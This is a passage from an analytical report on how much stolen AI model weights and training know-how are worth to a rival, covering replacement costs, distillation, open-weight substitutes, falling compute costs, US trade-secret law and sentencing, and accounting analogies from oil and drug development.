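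Public cases are consistent with this. According to The Cipher Brief, a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of its AI designs, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Even stealing both the weights and the secrets is of limited use without chips and engineers. In *AI 2027*, Russia gains little from the American secrets it steals for this reason.

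The two rivals from the opening example show how the values combine. A rival without the recipe would need $200 million to build an equally useful model, and one with the recipe, comparable data and a capable team would need $25 million. Suppose stolen code, documents and data put the first rival in the second's position. Suppose also that its next model would cost $400 million without them, and that what it learned from them cuts that by $175 million.

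| What the thief takes | Saved on this model | Saved on the next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Code, documents and data only | $175 million | $175 million | $350 million |
| Everything | $200 million | $175 million | $375 million |

The zero is slightly too low, since the thief could use the stolen model to help train the next one. The know-how is still worth more than the weights in this example because the thief can use it twice.

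The value of the weights also depends on what the thief has already taken. The weights save $200 million for a thief who has nothing else, but only $25 million for one who already has the code, documents and data, because that is the price of repeating the final run with current methods. Adding the value of stealing the weights alone to the value of stealing the other material alone would give $550 million, which counts $175 million of research on this model twice.

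## What would it cost a rival to reach the same capability without stealing?

The second company to reach a capability usually pays less than the first. It knows the goal is reachable, and it can learn from papers, from people who change jobs and from the finished product. The more it can learn this way, the less it saves by stealing weights. Replacement cost therefore differs from one rival to another. It also falls quickly, so a year-old figure can be several times too high.

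### What a follower can skip

In the earlier example, an owner with ten equally promising designs, each costing $10 million to test, could expect to spend $55 million finding the one that works. A rival that learns which design works spends $10 million. If the rival has only heard a rumour that narrows the choice to three designs, it spends $20 million on average.

In practice, followers can catch up quickly with very little information. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less computing. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and 4 × 10^25 for o1, though the o1 figure is close to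 a guess.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power. Even a rival that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would use those months to get further ahead. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their work, and can outbid followers for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. These are good reasons to expect followers to stay behind, but they matter less to replacement cost, because a rival that wants one particular model's capability doesn't need to overtake the company that made it.

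Denain and Wu looked for signs of these savings in company budgets. If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of a frontier company's. MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is only slightly above OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because they had data on only three companies, with large errors for each.

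Distillation might explain the difference between the two Chinese companies, since Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's answers on a large scale. But Z.ai may have done some of this too. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because the model could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web.

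More companies would improve the test, but budget shares still wouldn't show how much more a follower would have spent without a leader to learn from. Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on final runs, and a follower reaches the same capability with $90 million of experiments and $10 million of final runs. The follower spends 90% less, but final runs account for 10% of the budget at both companies.

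### What copying cost in older industries

Economists have measured that saving directly in other industries. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) reports figures on 48 important new products: 19 from chemicals, 16 from pharmaceuticals, 10 from electronics and 3 from machinery. Twelve had cost more than $5 million to develop, and about 70% were patented.

The study defined imitation cost as everything a second firm spends to get its own version to market, including development, plant and production start-up. It measured imitation time from the start of the second firm's applied research to the launch of its product. On average, copying cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Other firms had already copied 34 of the products, and the copying costs for the remaining 14 are estimates.

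In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield and colleagues attributed this to the original firm's know-how, which came from long experience with related products and which rivals couldn't get from a patent. AI developers have similar know-how in their recipes and the reasons behind them, which a weights file mostly leaves out.

If imitating GPT-4 cost the average 65% of its estimated $147 million total development cost, a rival would spend about $96 million. That is more than twice the $40 million amortised cost of the final run. The exact figure is unreliable because a chemical firm had to build a plant to make its copy, while a model developer can reuse its chips for its next model.

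### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can reproduce part of a rival's result through distillation, which means training on the outputs of the rival's model. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Epoch AI thinks those exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, while around 4 billion are enough to distil R1. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of the standard figure of $160 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

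The answers are cheap, but the follower still needs a model of its own to train on them. How much computing they save is hard to estimate. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. So large a gap suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold overall, but not tenfold. A fourfold saving would cut the cost of the $160 million run to $40 million.

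Quality also falls unevenly as the student gets smaller. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics contest.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
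| Distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-weight student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but scores more than 20 points lower on each of the other two tests. A thief gets the teacher itself, with no loss in performance. Epoch AI says that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a rival would also have to pay for. The owner can also withhold its strongest models from the public or offer them only to selected customers.

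### Does a free model cap the price of a stolen one?

If an open-weight model does the same job as a closed one, nobody should pay much for the closed model's stolen weights, whatever the owner spent on them.

In late 2026, the best free substitutes for stolen weights were open-weight models, which were close behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the leading open-weight models on an index of many tests and looked up when a public closed model had first reached each score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in hacking and other cybersecurity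 skills.

| What the comparison covers | Open-weight model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Overall, American models only (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Overall, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best at each date | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These gaps all measure how long ago the frontier was where the open models are now. Someone deciding whether to steal Fable 5.2 or wait for a free equivalent needs to know how long the open models will take to match it. The blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that estimating it requires a forecast, with assumptions about computing, talent and how much AI itself helps research.

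Past catch-up times are probably the best basis for that forecast. In the SemiAnalysis analysis *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested the leading models of three periods on the benchmarks of their time. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1's first version. In the current period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues describe the catch-up time as halving from one period to the next. That slightly overstates the latest drop, but catch-up times are clearly getting shorter.

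For a rival that can wait, build or steal, the most the weights are worth is the smaller of two amounts:

cost of waiting = monthly benefit × months until an equal free model

cost of building = price of its own model + monthly benefit × months to build it

Suppose a stolen model would earn a rival $20 million a month more than the best free one, and that the rival could train an equal model in three months for $160 million. Building would cost $220 million, including the $60 million in earnings lost during those three months. If an equal free model appears after four months, waiting for it costs $80 million in lost earnings, so the stolen weights are worth at most $80 million. If it appears after a year, waiting costs $240 million, which is more than building, so the weights are worth at most $220 million.

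So free models cap the value of stolen weights at the cost of waiting for an equally capable free model. That cost is zero only for buyers whose needs today's open models already meet. Many buyers are in that position. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, saying that cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

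The same can be true of criminals, despite the gap in cybersecurity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A criminal group content with attacks like these has little reason to steal a better model. But a government that wants to break into well-defended networks might value those six or seven months very highly.

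Benchmarks may also make the substitute look better than it is, because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for daily work. It preferred Fable partly for the software Anthropic has built around it, though, and a thief who took only the weights wouldn't get that software either.

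The supply of free models isn't guaranteed. Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success, but Alibaba has moved towards closed releases and Meta has gone back and forth, according to Epoch AI. If the best followers stopped publishing weights, rivals could wait much longer for a free equivalent, which would raise the cap on what stolen weights are worth.

The cap is also higher for a model that its owner hasn't released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. A thief who took a model at the start of a delay that long would have it almost four months before the public. If open models took another four months to catch up, the thief's lead over anyone using free models would be nearly eight months.

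### How fast the cost falls

Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a training run that costs C today will cost this much after t months:

C × g^(−t/12)

The value of g in the formula is very uncertain. Older estimates put it at about three for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, which agrees with the eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Newer estimates are higher.

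Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from using more computing and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

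e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A small change in k makes a big difference because k is in the exponent. One family of Meta models alone gives a factor of 4, and another gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

They left out distilled models to isolate the effect of the final run's computing. A real follower can use distillation, so its costs may fall faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, measured this directly. It tracked the least computing that any developer had needed to reach each level of capability. The median result was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold.

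The results for individual capability levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a critic argued in the comments that this spread made the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that two unusually wasteful models had inflated the result, but withdrew that objection after the post's author removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. For one capability level, the critic then predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, which the author also considered quite likely. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold.

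Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the newest estimate, from February 2026. Its best guess is tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, though its author admits that the number might change from one day to the next.

| Source | Central estimate of g | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older work | 3 | not given | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Frontier models, without distilled ones |
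| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | All training |
| MIRI | 20 | 2–200 | Catching up, by any method |

For a run that costs $160 million today, these rates give very different prices later on:

| Months from now | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $122 million | $102 million | $90 million | $76 million |
| 6 | $92 million | $65 million | $51 million | $36 million |
| 12 | $53 million | $27 million | $16 million | $8 million |
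| 24 | $18 million | $4 million | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |

Which column applies depends on whether the rival can train on other companies' models. If it can, its costs might plausibly fall 10- or 20-fold in a year. Otherwise, a 3- to 6-fold fall is a safer assumption. Even at the slowest rate, the cost of replacing the run falls by two thirds within a year, so any valuation of stolen weights needs a date.

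The money needed to match a given capability probably falls more slowly than the computing needed, because some of the saving in computing comes from better data, which a rival may also have to buy. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs aren't different enough to explain that. Epoch AI thinks most of the improvement comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions.

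Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper that Epoch AI discusses, compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A rival that can afford only small runs might therefore gain less than the average improvement.

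The formula also covers only the final run. If the rival must spend another $100 million on staff, data and experiments, and those costs don't fall, its total drops by about half after a year at g = 6, from $260 million to $127 million. The cost of the run alone drops by five sixths.

### When a rival can't buy the replacement

All these prices hold only if a rival can get the chips. The $160 million run needs 40,000 H100s for 12 weeks. Many companies couldn't rent that many at any reasonable price, and Chinese companies also face American export controls. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese developers to narrow little in the next two or three years, though smuggling and foreign cloud services ease the shortage somewhat.

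A rival short of chips pays mostly in time. Suppose it can spare only 5,000 H100s. The run takes 80 million GPU-hours, so starting today it would need 16,000 hours, or about 22 months. It could do better by waiting for more efficient methods and training later. If it waits w months and g is 6, the total time in months is

w + 22 × 6^(−w/12)

The rival finishes soonest, after about 15 months, if it waits about 8 months and then trains for slightly less than 7. By then the run costs only $48 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Valuing the weights at $48 million would ignore the 15 months that stealing them would save. A rival with 40,000 chips gains nothing by waiting, and theft saves it only the 12-week run plus any time it would have spent on experiments.

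The wait for an equally good free model limits the time theft saves, as well as the money. If an open-weight model of that quality appears after four months, both rivals can download it. Theft then saves the rival with few chips four months instead of 15, while the other rival still saves about three months.

One way to express scarcity in dollars is to price the chips at what the rival would pay for more of them. If it would pay $6 per GPU-hour but can find none for sale, the GPU time for the run is worth $480 million to it, not $160 million. This works for a company that can estimate what its other projects would earn with the same chips, but it works badly for a government that wants a military advantage before a particular date, because no market sets a price for getting that advantage sooner.

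Developers guard their know-how partly because it can save rivals time. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The value of a month's lead can also change. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If rivals have sped up as much, a stolen model will lose its value in about half the time. If they haven't, a four-month lead over them now represents about as much progress as an eight-month lead did in 2025.

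## How do courts and accountants count avoided research and failures?

The maximum criminal fine in the United States for a company that steals a trade secret depends partly on the research costs it avoided. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*, the maximum is $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research, design and other reproduction costs the company avoided. Congress added the value-based limit in 2016, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2016). Before then, the maximum was a flat $5 million. For economic espionage, which means stealing to benefit a foreign government, the U.S. Code sets the maximum at $10 million or three times the value.

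A closed model's weights should qualify as a trade secret because the owner takes steps to keep them secret and their value depends partly on rivals not having them. Weights that anyone may download do not qualify.

The formula gives different maximum fines for the two hypothetical rivals introduced at the start. The rival that knows the recipe avoids spending $20 million, so its fine could reach $60 million. The rival without the recipe avoids spending $195 million, so its fine could reach $585 million. The $500 million that the owner spent doesn't affect either limit.

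Actual fines can be far lower. The Chinese radio maker Hytera hired engineers from the American company Motorola Solutions, who brought source code and technical documents with them. Hytera used these to develop its own digital radios for a fraction of what Motorola had spent. Federal prosecutors calculated a fine of $454 million to $908 million under the sentencing guidelines but agreed to cap it at $60 million (Critical Comms, *Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal tech from Motorola*, 2025). The judge fined Hytera $50 million in March 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology*, 2026). He also found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits, but Hytera had already paid enough in a civil case to cover that.

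### Prison sentences depend on what the thief intended

A person who steals a trade secret faces up to ten years in prison per count. Federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses, and define loss as the greater of what the victim lost and what the thief intended the victim to lose. Under the guidelines' commentary, a court can estimate the loss from the cost of developing the trade secret or from how much the theft reduced its value. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted this passage of the commentary in 2019.

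A model's development cost can be far higher than the value its owner loses when the weights are stolen. If police recover the hypothetical model's weights before anyone has used them, its development cost is still $500 million, but its value to the owner may not have fallen at all.

The choice between the cost of the final run and total development cost would also affect the sentence. Under the loss table that applied until November 2026, a $50 million loss raised the offence level by 22, and a $500 million loss raised it by 28. For a first offender with no other adjustments, the recommended sentence would be about seven years for the smaller loss and about fourteen for the larger, though the ten-year maximum on a single count would limit the latter. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which took effect on 1 November, raised the loss thresholds,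 so the same loss may now add less to a sentence. *Inflation as Good News* (2026), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, sets out the new thresholds for defence lawyers.

Prosecutors can't rely on development cost alone to justify a longer sentence. In *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had sent about 200 documents to a start-up she had co-founded in China. The government's economist put the intended loss at more than $1 billion, which would have produced a recommended sentence of life in prison, although the plea agreement limited it to ten years. The trial judge accepted the defence's figure of zero because the start-up had developed no product from the documents and the government had not shown that Xue meant to cost her employer money. The judge sentenced her to eight months.

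A federal appeals court upheld that result in 2022, holding that the cost of developing a secret can help measure an intended loss only if there is evidence that the thief wanted to cause a loss of that size. Another appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2016 about a trader who copied his employers' trading algorithms. Intended loss can still lengthen a sentence when there is enough evidence of purpose. In January 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2026) upheld the use of intended loss against Juan Martinez, who had conspired to steal trade secrets and argued that the estimate rested on too little evidence.

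Under this test, the intended loss depends heavily on what the thief plans to do with the weights. Someone who copies a model to undercut the owner's prices clearly intends to take the owner's revenue. A spy who steals the same model to speed up a government's research may not intend any financial harm, so the intended loss could be zero even if the theft saves that government hundreds of millions of dollars.

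### When can the owner claim what the thief saved?

An owner can also sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which allows it to recover its losses plus any unjust enrichment of the thief that those losses don't already cover. Appeals courts disagree about whether avoided research costs count as enrichment when the owner still has a valuable secret. Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues (2026), four lawyers writing for the American Bar Association, trace the disagreement in *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases*.

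The rule most generous to owners comes from *PPG Industries Inc v. Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass Co. Ltd*, which the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided in 2022. A former PPG employee gave the Chinese glassmaker a confidential report on a new plastic for aircraft windows. The glassmaker then asked PPG's subcontractor to make the same moulds for it, and the subcontractor warned PPG. The glassmaker argued that it owed nothing because it had gained nothing commercially. The judges accepted that it had earned nothing but held that a benefit "can be a cost that was avoided." They upheld an award of $8.8 million for research and development, which the trial court had tripled to $26.4 million.

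PPG gave evidence of its own spending on the plastic, and the court used that historical cost to estimate what the thief had avoided spending. This is convenient because the owner has records, while the thief never developed the product independently. For model weights, the estimate could be badly wrong. The owner of the invented model would show the court $500 million of spending, but the uninformed rival could have built an equally useful model for $200 million.

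An earlier case, *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services*, gives defendants an argument for a lower figure. Tata, an Indian company, had used files from the American software company Epic to compare their products and plan its entry into the American market. Tata's expert testified that the estimate of its avoided research should be 30–40% lower because labour cost less in India. The court awarded $140 million on that basis, and the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld that part of the award in 2020. A Chinese AI company could make the same argument about its researchers' pay. It could probably lower the figure more by showing that published methods had made the training cheaper, or that it already knew most of the method.

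The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected avoided costs as damages in *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd. v. the TriZetto Grp* (2023). Syntel had worked as a subcontractor for TriZetto, which makes software for health insurers, and kept using TriZetto's trade secrets after losing permission. TriZetto's expert calculated that TriZetto had lost $8.5 million in profits and that Syntel had avoided about $285 million in research and development costs. The jury had awarded the $285 million, plus $570 million in punitive damages.

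The appeals court threw out the avoided-cost award because TriZetto still had its secrets, their commercial value was intact, and its lost profits already accounted for what Syntel had gained at its expense. The judges reasoned that awarding the research costs as well would punish Syntel rather than compensate TriZetto. A new trial ended in an award of $70 million for lost profits, according to the law firm Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)*. That is a quarter of the first compensatory award but eight times the original estimate of lost profits.

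The Second Circuit said that avoided costs could be justified in a future case, depending on how far the thief had used the secret to develop a competing product, how much of the secret's value to the owner the theft had destroyed, and whether anyone could stop the thief from profiting further. Yoo (2026) argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the court has since limited the ruling's reach.

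Motorola's civil case against Hytera then made the split between courts less clear, as Law360's *7th Circ. Ruling Muddies Split on Trade Secret Damages* (2024) explains. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit found that Hytera was struggling to develop its own digital radios in 2006 and decided to "leapfrog Motorola" by stealing. In 2024 the court upheld an award that included avoided research costs, and it agreed with the Second Circuit that the owner must have suffered some harm beyond its actual losses. The judges found such harm fairly easily, because building a competing product from a stolen secret makes the secret less valuable to its owner. According to Smolowe and colleagues, the trial judge had cut the compensation from $345.8 million to $135.8 million and set punitive damages at $271.6 million. The Supreme Court declined to hear either *Syntel* or *Motorola*.

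Suppose the rival that doesn't know the recipe steals the invented model's weights. This is roughly what each ruling would allow the owner to claim for avoided research:

| Ruling | Owner recovers the files before anyone uses them | Rival launches a competing service |
|---|---|---|
| *PPG* | $200 million | $200 million |
| *Syntel* | $0 | Up to $200 million, depending on the three factors |
| *Motorola* | Probably $0 | $200 million, less any overlap with other damages |

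The overlap between profits and avoided costs can be large. Suppose the rival earns $300 million from the stolen model after running costs. If it had spent $200 million to build its own model and earned the same, it would have kept $100 million, so the theft left it $200 million better off. A court that took both the $300 million and the avoided $200 million would charge it $500 million for a $200 million benefit.

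The *Syntel* rule works best when a court can make the thief stop. A judge in New York can order an American company to delete a stolen model and punish it for refusing, but can't do much about copies in another country or weights posted online. In those cases the second and third factors favour the owner, so the ruling may be less of an obstacle for owners of stolen weights than the result for TriZetto suggests. But an owner that can't stop a foreign thief may not be able to collect damages from it either.

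### Google's AI secrets had no agreed price

The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets ended without a convincing estimate of their value. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account in a year, and a later indictment alleged more than 1,000. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to train large models. Because he took the means of producing weights, his case is closer to a theft of algorithmic insights than to a theft of a model.

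A jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Jurors had heard that the files would let him skip much of a design process that took Google more than ten years and millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). This was an avoided-cost argument, though "millions" is too vague to value the files. His lawyer replied that he had never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them.

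In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

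The dispute then turned to loss. The defence argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors couldn't prove Ding had meant to hurt it financially, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On that view, the sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000.

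None of these amounts is a plausible price for Google's training infrastructure. Restitution repays a victim's losses and some of its expenses but doesn't measure what a competitor would have had to spend. The sentence was longer than the defence's range but far shorter than is normal for a loss in the tens of millions, so Chhabria probably gave little weight to what the technology had cost to develop. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and in the autumn the State Department sanctioned his business network.

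A criminal loss figure may have little to do with a secret's commercial value, as an earlier Google case shows. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project with thousands of files and later joined Uber. In his plea agreement, he accepted a loss of up to $1.5 million for one stolen document, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison for what the judge called the "biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen." Two years earlier, Uber had settled a civil suit over the same technology with shares worth about $245 million. The settlement covered much more than one document, but the criminal figure alone still greatly understates what the companies thought was at stake.

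### Dry wells

None of these cases was decided on whether the cost of research includes failed experiments. American trade secret law protects knowledge of what doesn't work, which lawyers call negative know-how, but it does not determine how much of a failure's cost should be counted toward the eventual success.

Oil companies have to decide how to count failures in their accounts, because many exploratory wells find nothing. American rules allow two methods. Under full-cost accounting, a company records the cost of both dry and productive wells as an asset and charges it against income gradually as it pumps the oil. Under successful-efforts accounting, the company charges the cost of a dry exploratory well against income as soon as it knows the well is dry, so only productive wells remain on its books as an asset.

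Suppose a company drills six exploratory wells at $10 million each and only the last finds oil. Its books show the oilfield at $60 million under full-cost accounting and $10 million under successful-efforts accounting, though the company has spent the same money and owns the same oil either way. For an AI model, total development cost corresponds to the full-cost figure, and the cost of the final training run is close to the successful-efforts figure.

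Despite its name, successful efforts accounting includes some failures in the cost of an asset. If a company drills a dry well inside a field it already knows to contain oil, it keeps the cost as part of the asset, because a few such wells are a normal part of developing a field. Hugging Face's restart of SmolLM3's training is roughly similar, because the company was already committed to a recipe that worked when a bug forced it to restart. A valuer could reasonably include that restart in the cost of the model and still exclude a new architecture that the company tried and dropped.

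Neither method was meant to show what the oil is worth. In 1977 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, told all oil companies to use successful efforts. Smaller companies objected that writing off dry wells at once would make their profits erratic and investors harder to find. In 1978 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies report, decided to permit both methods. It considered both inadequate because neither recorded the value of a discovery, and it proposed that companies report the estimated value of their reserves instead. It dropped that plan in 1981 after concluding that the estimates were too uncertain.

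The full-cost rules include a safeguard that would be useful for pricing weights. A company may not carry its wells at more than a ceiling based mainly on the present value of expected income from its proven reserves. If the six wells cost $60 million but found only $40 million worth of oil, the company must write off the other $20 million. For model weights, the cost of waiting for an equally good free model could serve as the ceiling. Without a ceiling, a developer that wasted more money on failures would appear to own a more valuable model.

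The comparison is less useful for theft, because stealing oil, unlike copying weights, leaves the owner with less of it. Oil also has a market price, which doesn't depend on who found it or how many dry wells they drilled first. The closest equivalent to stolen weights in the oil business might be a stolen survey showing where to drill. A rival with the survey can avoid dry wells, and its savings depend on how many it would otherwise have drilled.

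American accounting rules generally require companies to charge research and development costs against income immediately, with exceptions for some software costs, so AI developers can't simply choose between the two oil methods. A developer's balance sheet may therefore show little or nothing for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

### Failed drugs

Studies of drug development costs follow the full-cost approach. The best-known, *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* by Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen (2016), used confidential data on 106 drugs from ten companies. It estimated that each approved drug cost $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars, including the cost of failed candidates.

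The method starts with the average cost of each of the three phases of human trials: $25.3 million, $58.6 million and $255.4 million. About 60% of the candidates that entered the first phase reached the second, 21% reached the third and 12% won approval. The expected spending on one candidate is therefore

25.3 + 0.5952 × 58.6 + 0.2114 × 255.4 ≈ $114.2 million

Since only 12% of candidates succeed, each approval has to carry the cost of more than eight attempts:

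$114.2 million ÷ 0.1183 ≈ $965 million

Laboratory research and animal testing before human trials add $430 million. The last addition is the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while waiting more than ten years for a result. DiMasi and colleagues set it at 10.5% a year after inflation.

| What the figure includes | Cost per approved drug | Multiple of its own trials |
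|---|---|---|
| The drug's own trials, at average cost | $339 million | 1 |
| Plus trials of drugs that failed | $965 million | 2.8 |
| Plus research before human trials | $1,395 million | 4.1 |
| Plus the cost of capital | $2,558 million | 7.5 |

Counting failures and early research makes a drug about four times as expensive as its own trials. This is close to the multiple of 3.7 for a typical large language model, calculated from project records with staff included. The similarity is probably a coincidence, but both sets of figures cause the same confusion, since people quote both $339 million and $2.6 billion as the cost of a drug.

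The main objection to the study is that outsiders can't check it. The companies supplied the data in confidence, and the research centre at Tufts University where DiMasi worked received money from the drug industry, which uses high cost estimates to defend high prices. Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten (2020) used public financial filings instead. They found enough information on 63 of the 355 drugs that American regulators approved between 2009 and 2018. Their median cost was roughly $1 billion, which also includes failures and the cost of capital. Their sample contained many drugs from small companies, which may cost less to develop, so the lower figure doesn't disprove the higher one. Both studies also depend on which companies' drugs the researchers could see data on. Estimates of AI development costs have the same weakness, because most of the records belong to companies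 with an interest in how expensive their work appears.

Critics also object to the cost of capital, which makes up 45% of the $2.6 billion although no company ever received a bill for it. It hardly matters for AI models. If a developer spends $500 million evenly over 18 months, the same 10.5% rate adds about $39 million, or 8% of the amount spent, compared with 83% for drugs.

Dividing by the success rate would work well for failed full-size training runs. If a company completes three similar runs and only two produce a model good enough to release, each released model should be assigned the cost of one and a half runs. The method works poorly for ablations, because they don't succeed or fail in the way a drug candidate does. An experiment that shows a change to be useless still helps the developer choose the final recipe. AI models also have no equivalent of regulatory approval to separate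 successes from failures, and a disappointing model may still become a cheaper product or a source of training data for the next one.

Industry averages can help a valuer estimate what a typical developer would spend, but they can't show what a particular rival avoids spending by stealing. In both industries, a rival that already knows about a failure doesn't have to pay to repeat it. The cost of DeepSeek's failed rounding test is part of DeepSeek's own development cost, but it isn't part of what a rival saves through theft, because the rival could already avoid that expense by reading DeepSeek's technical report.

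## How does the choice of figure change a security decision?

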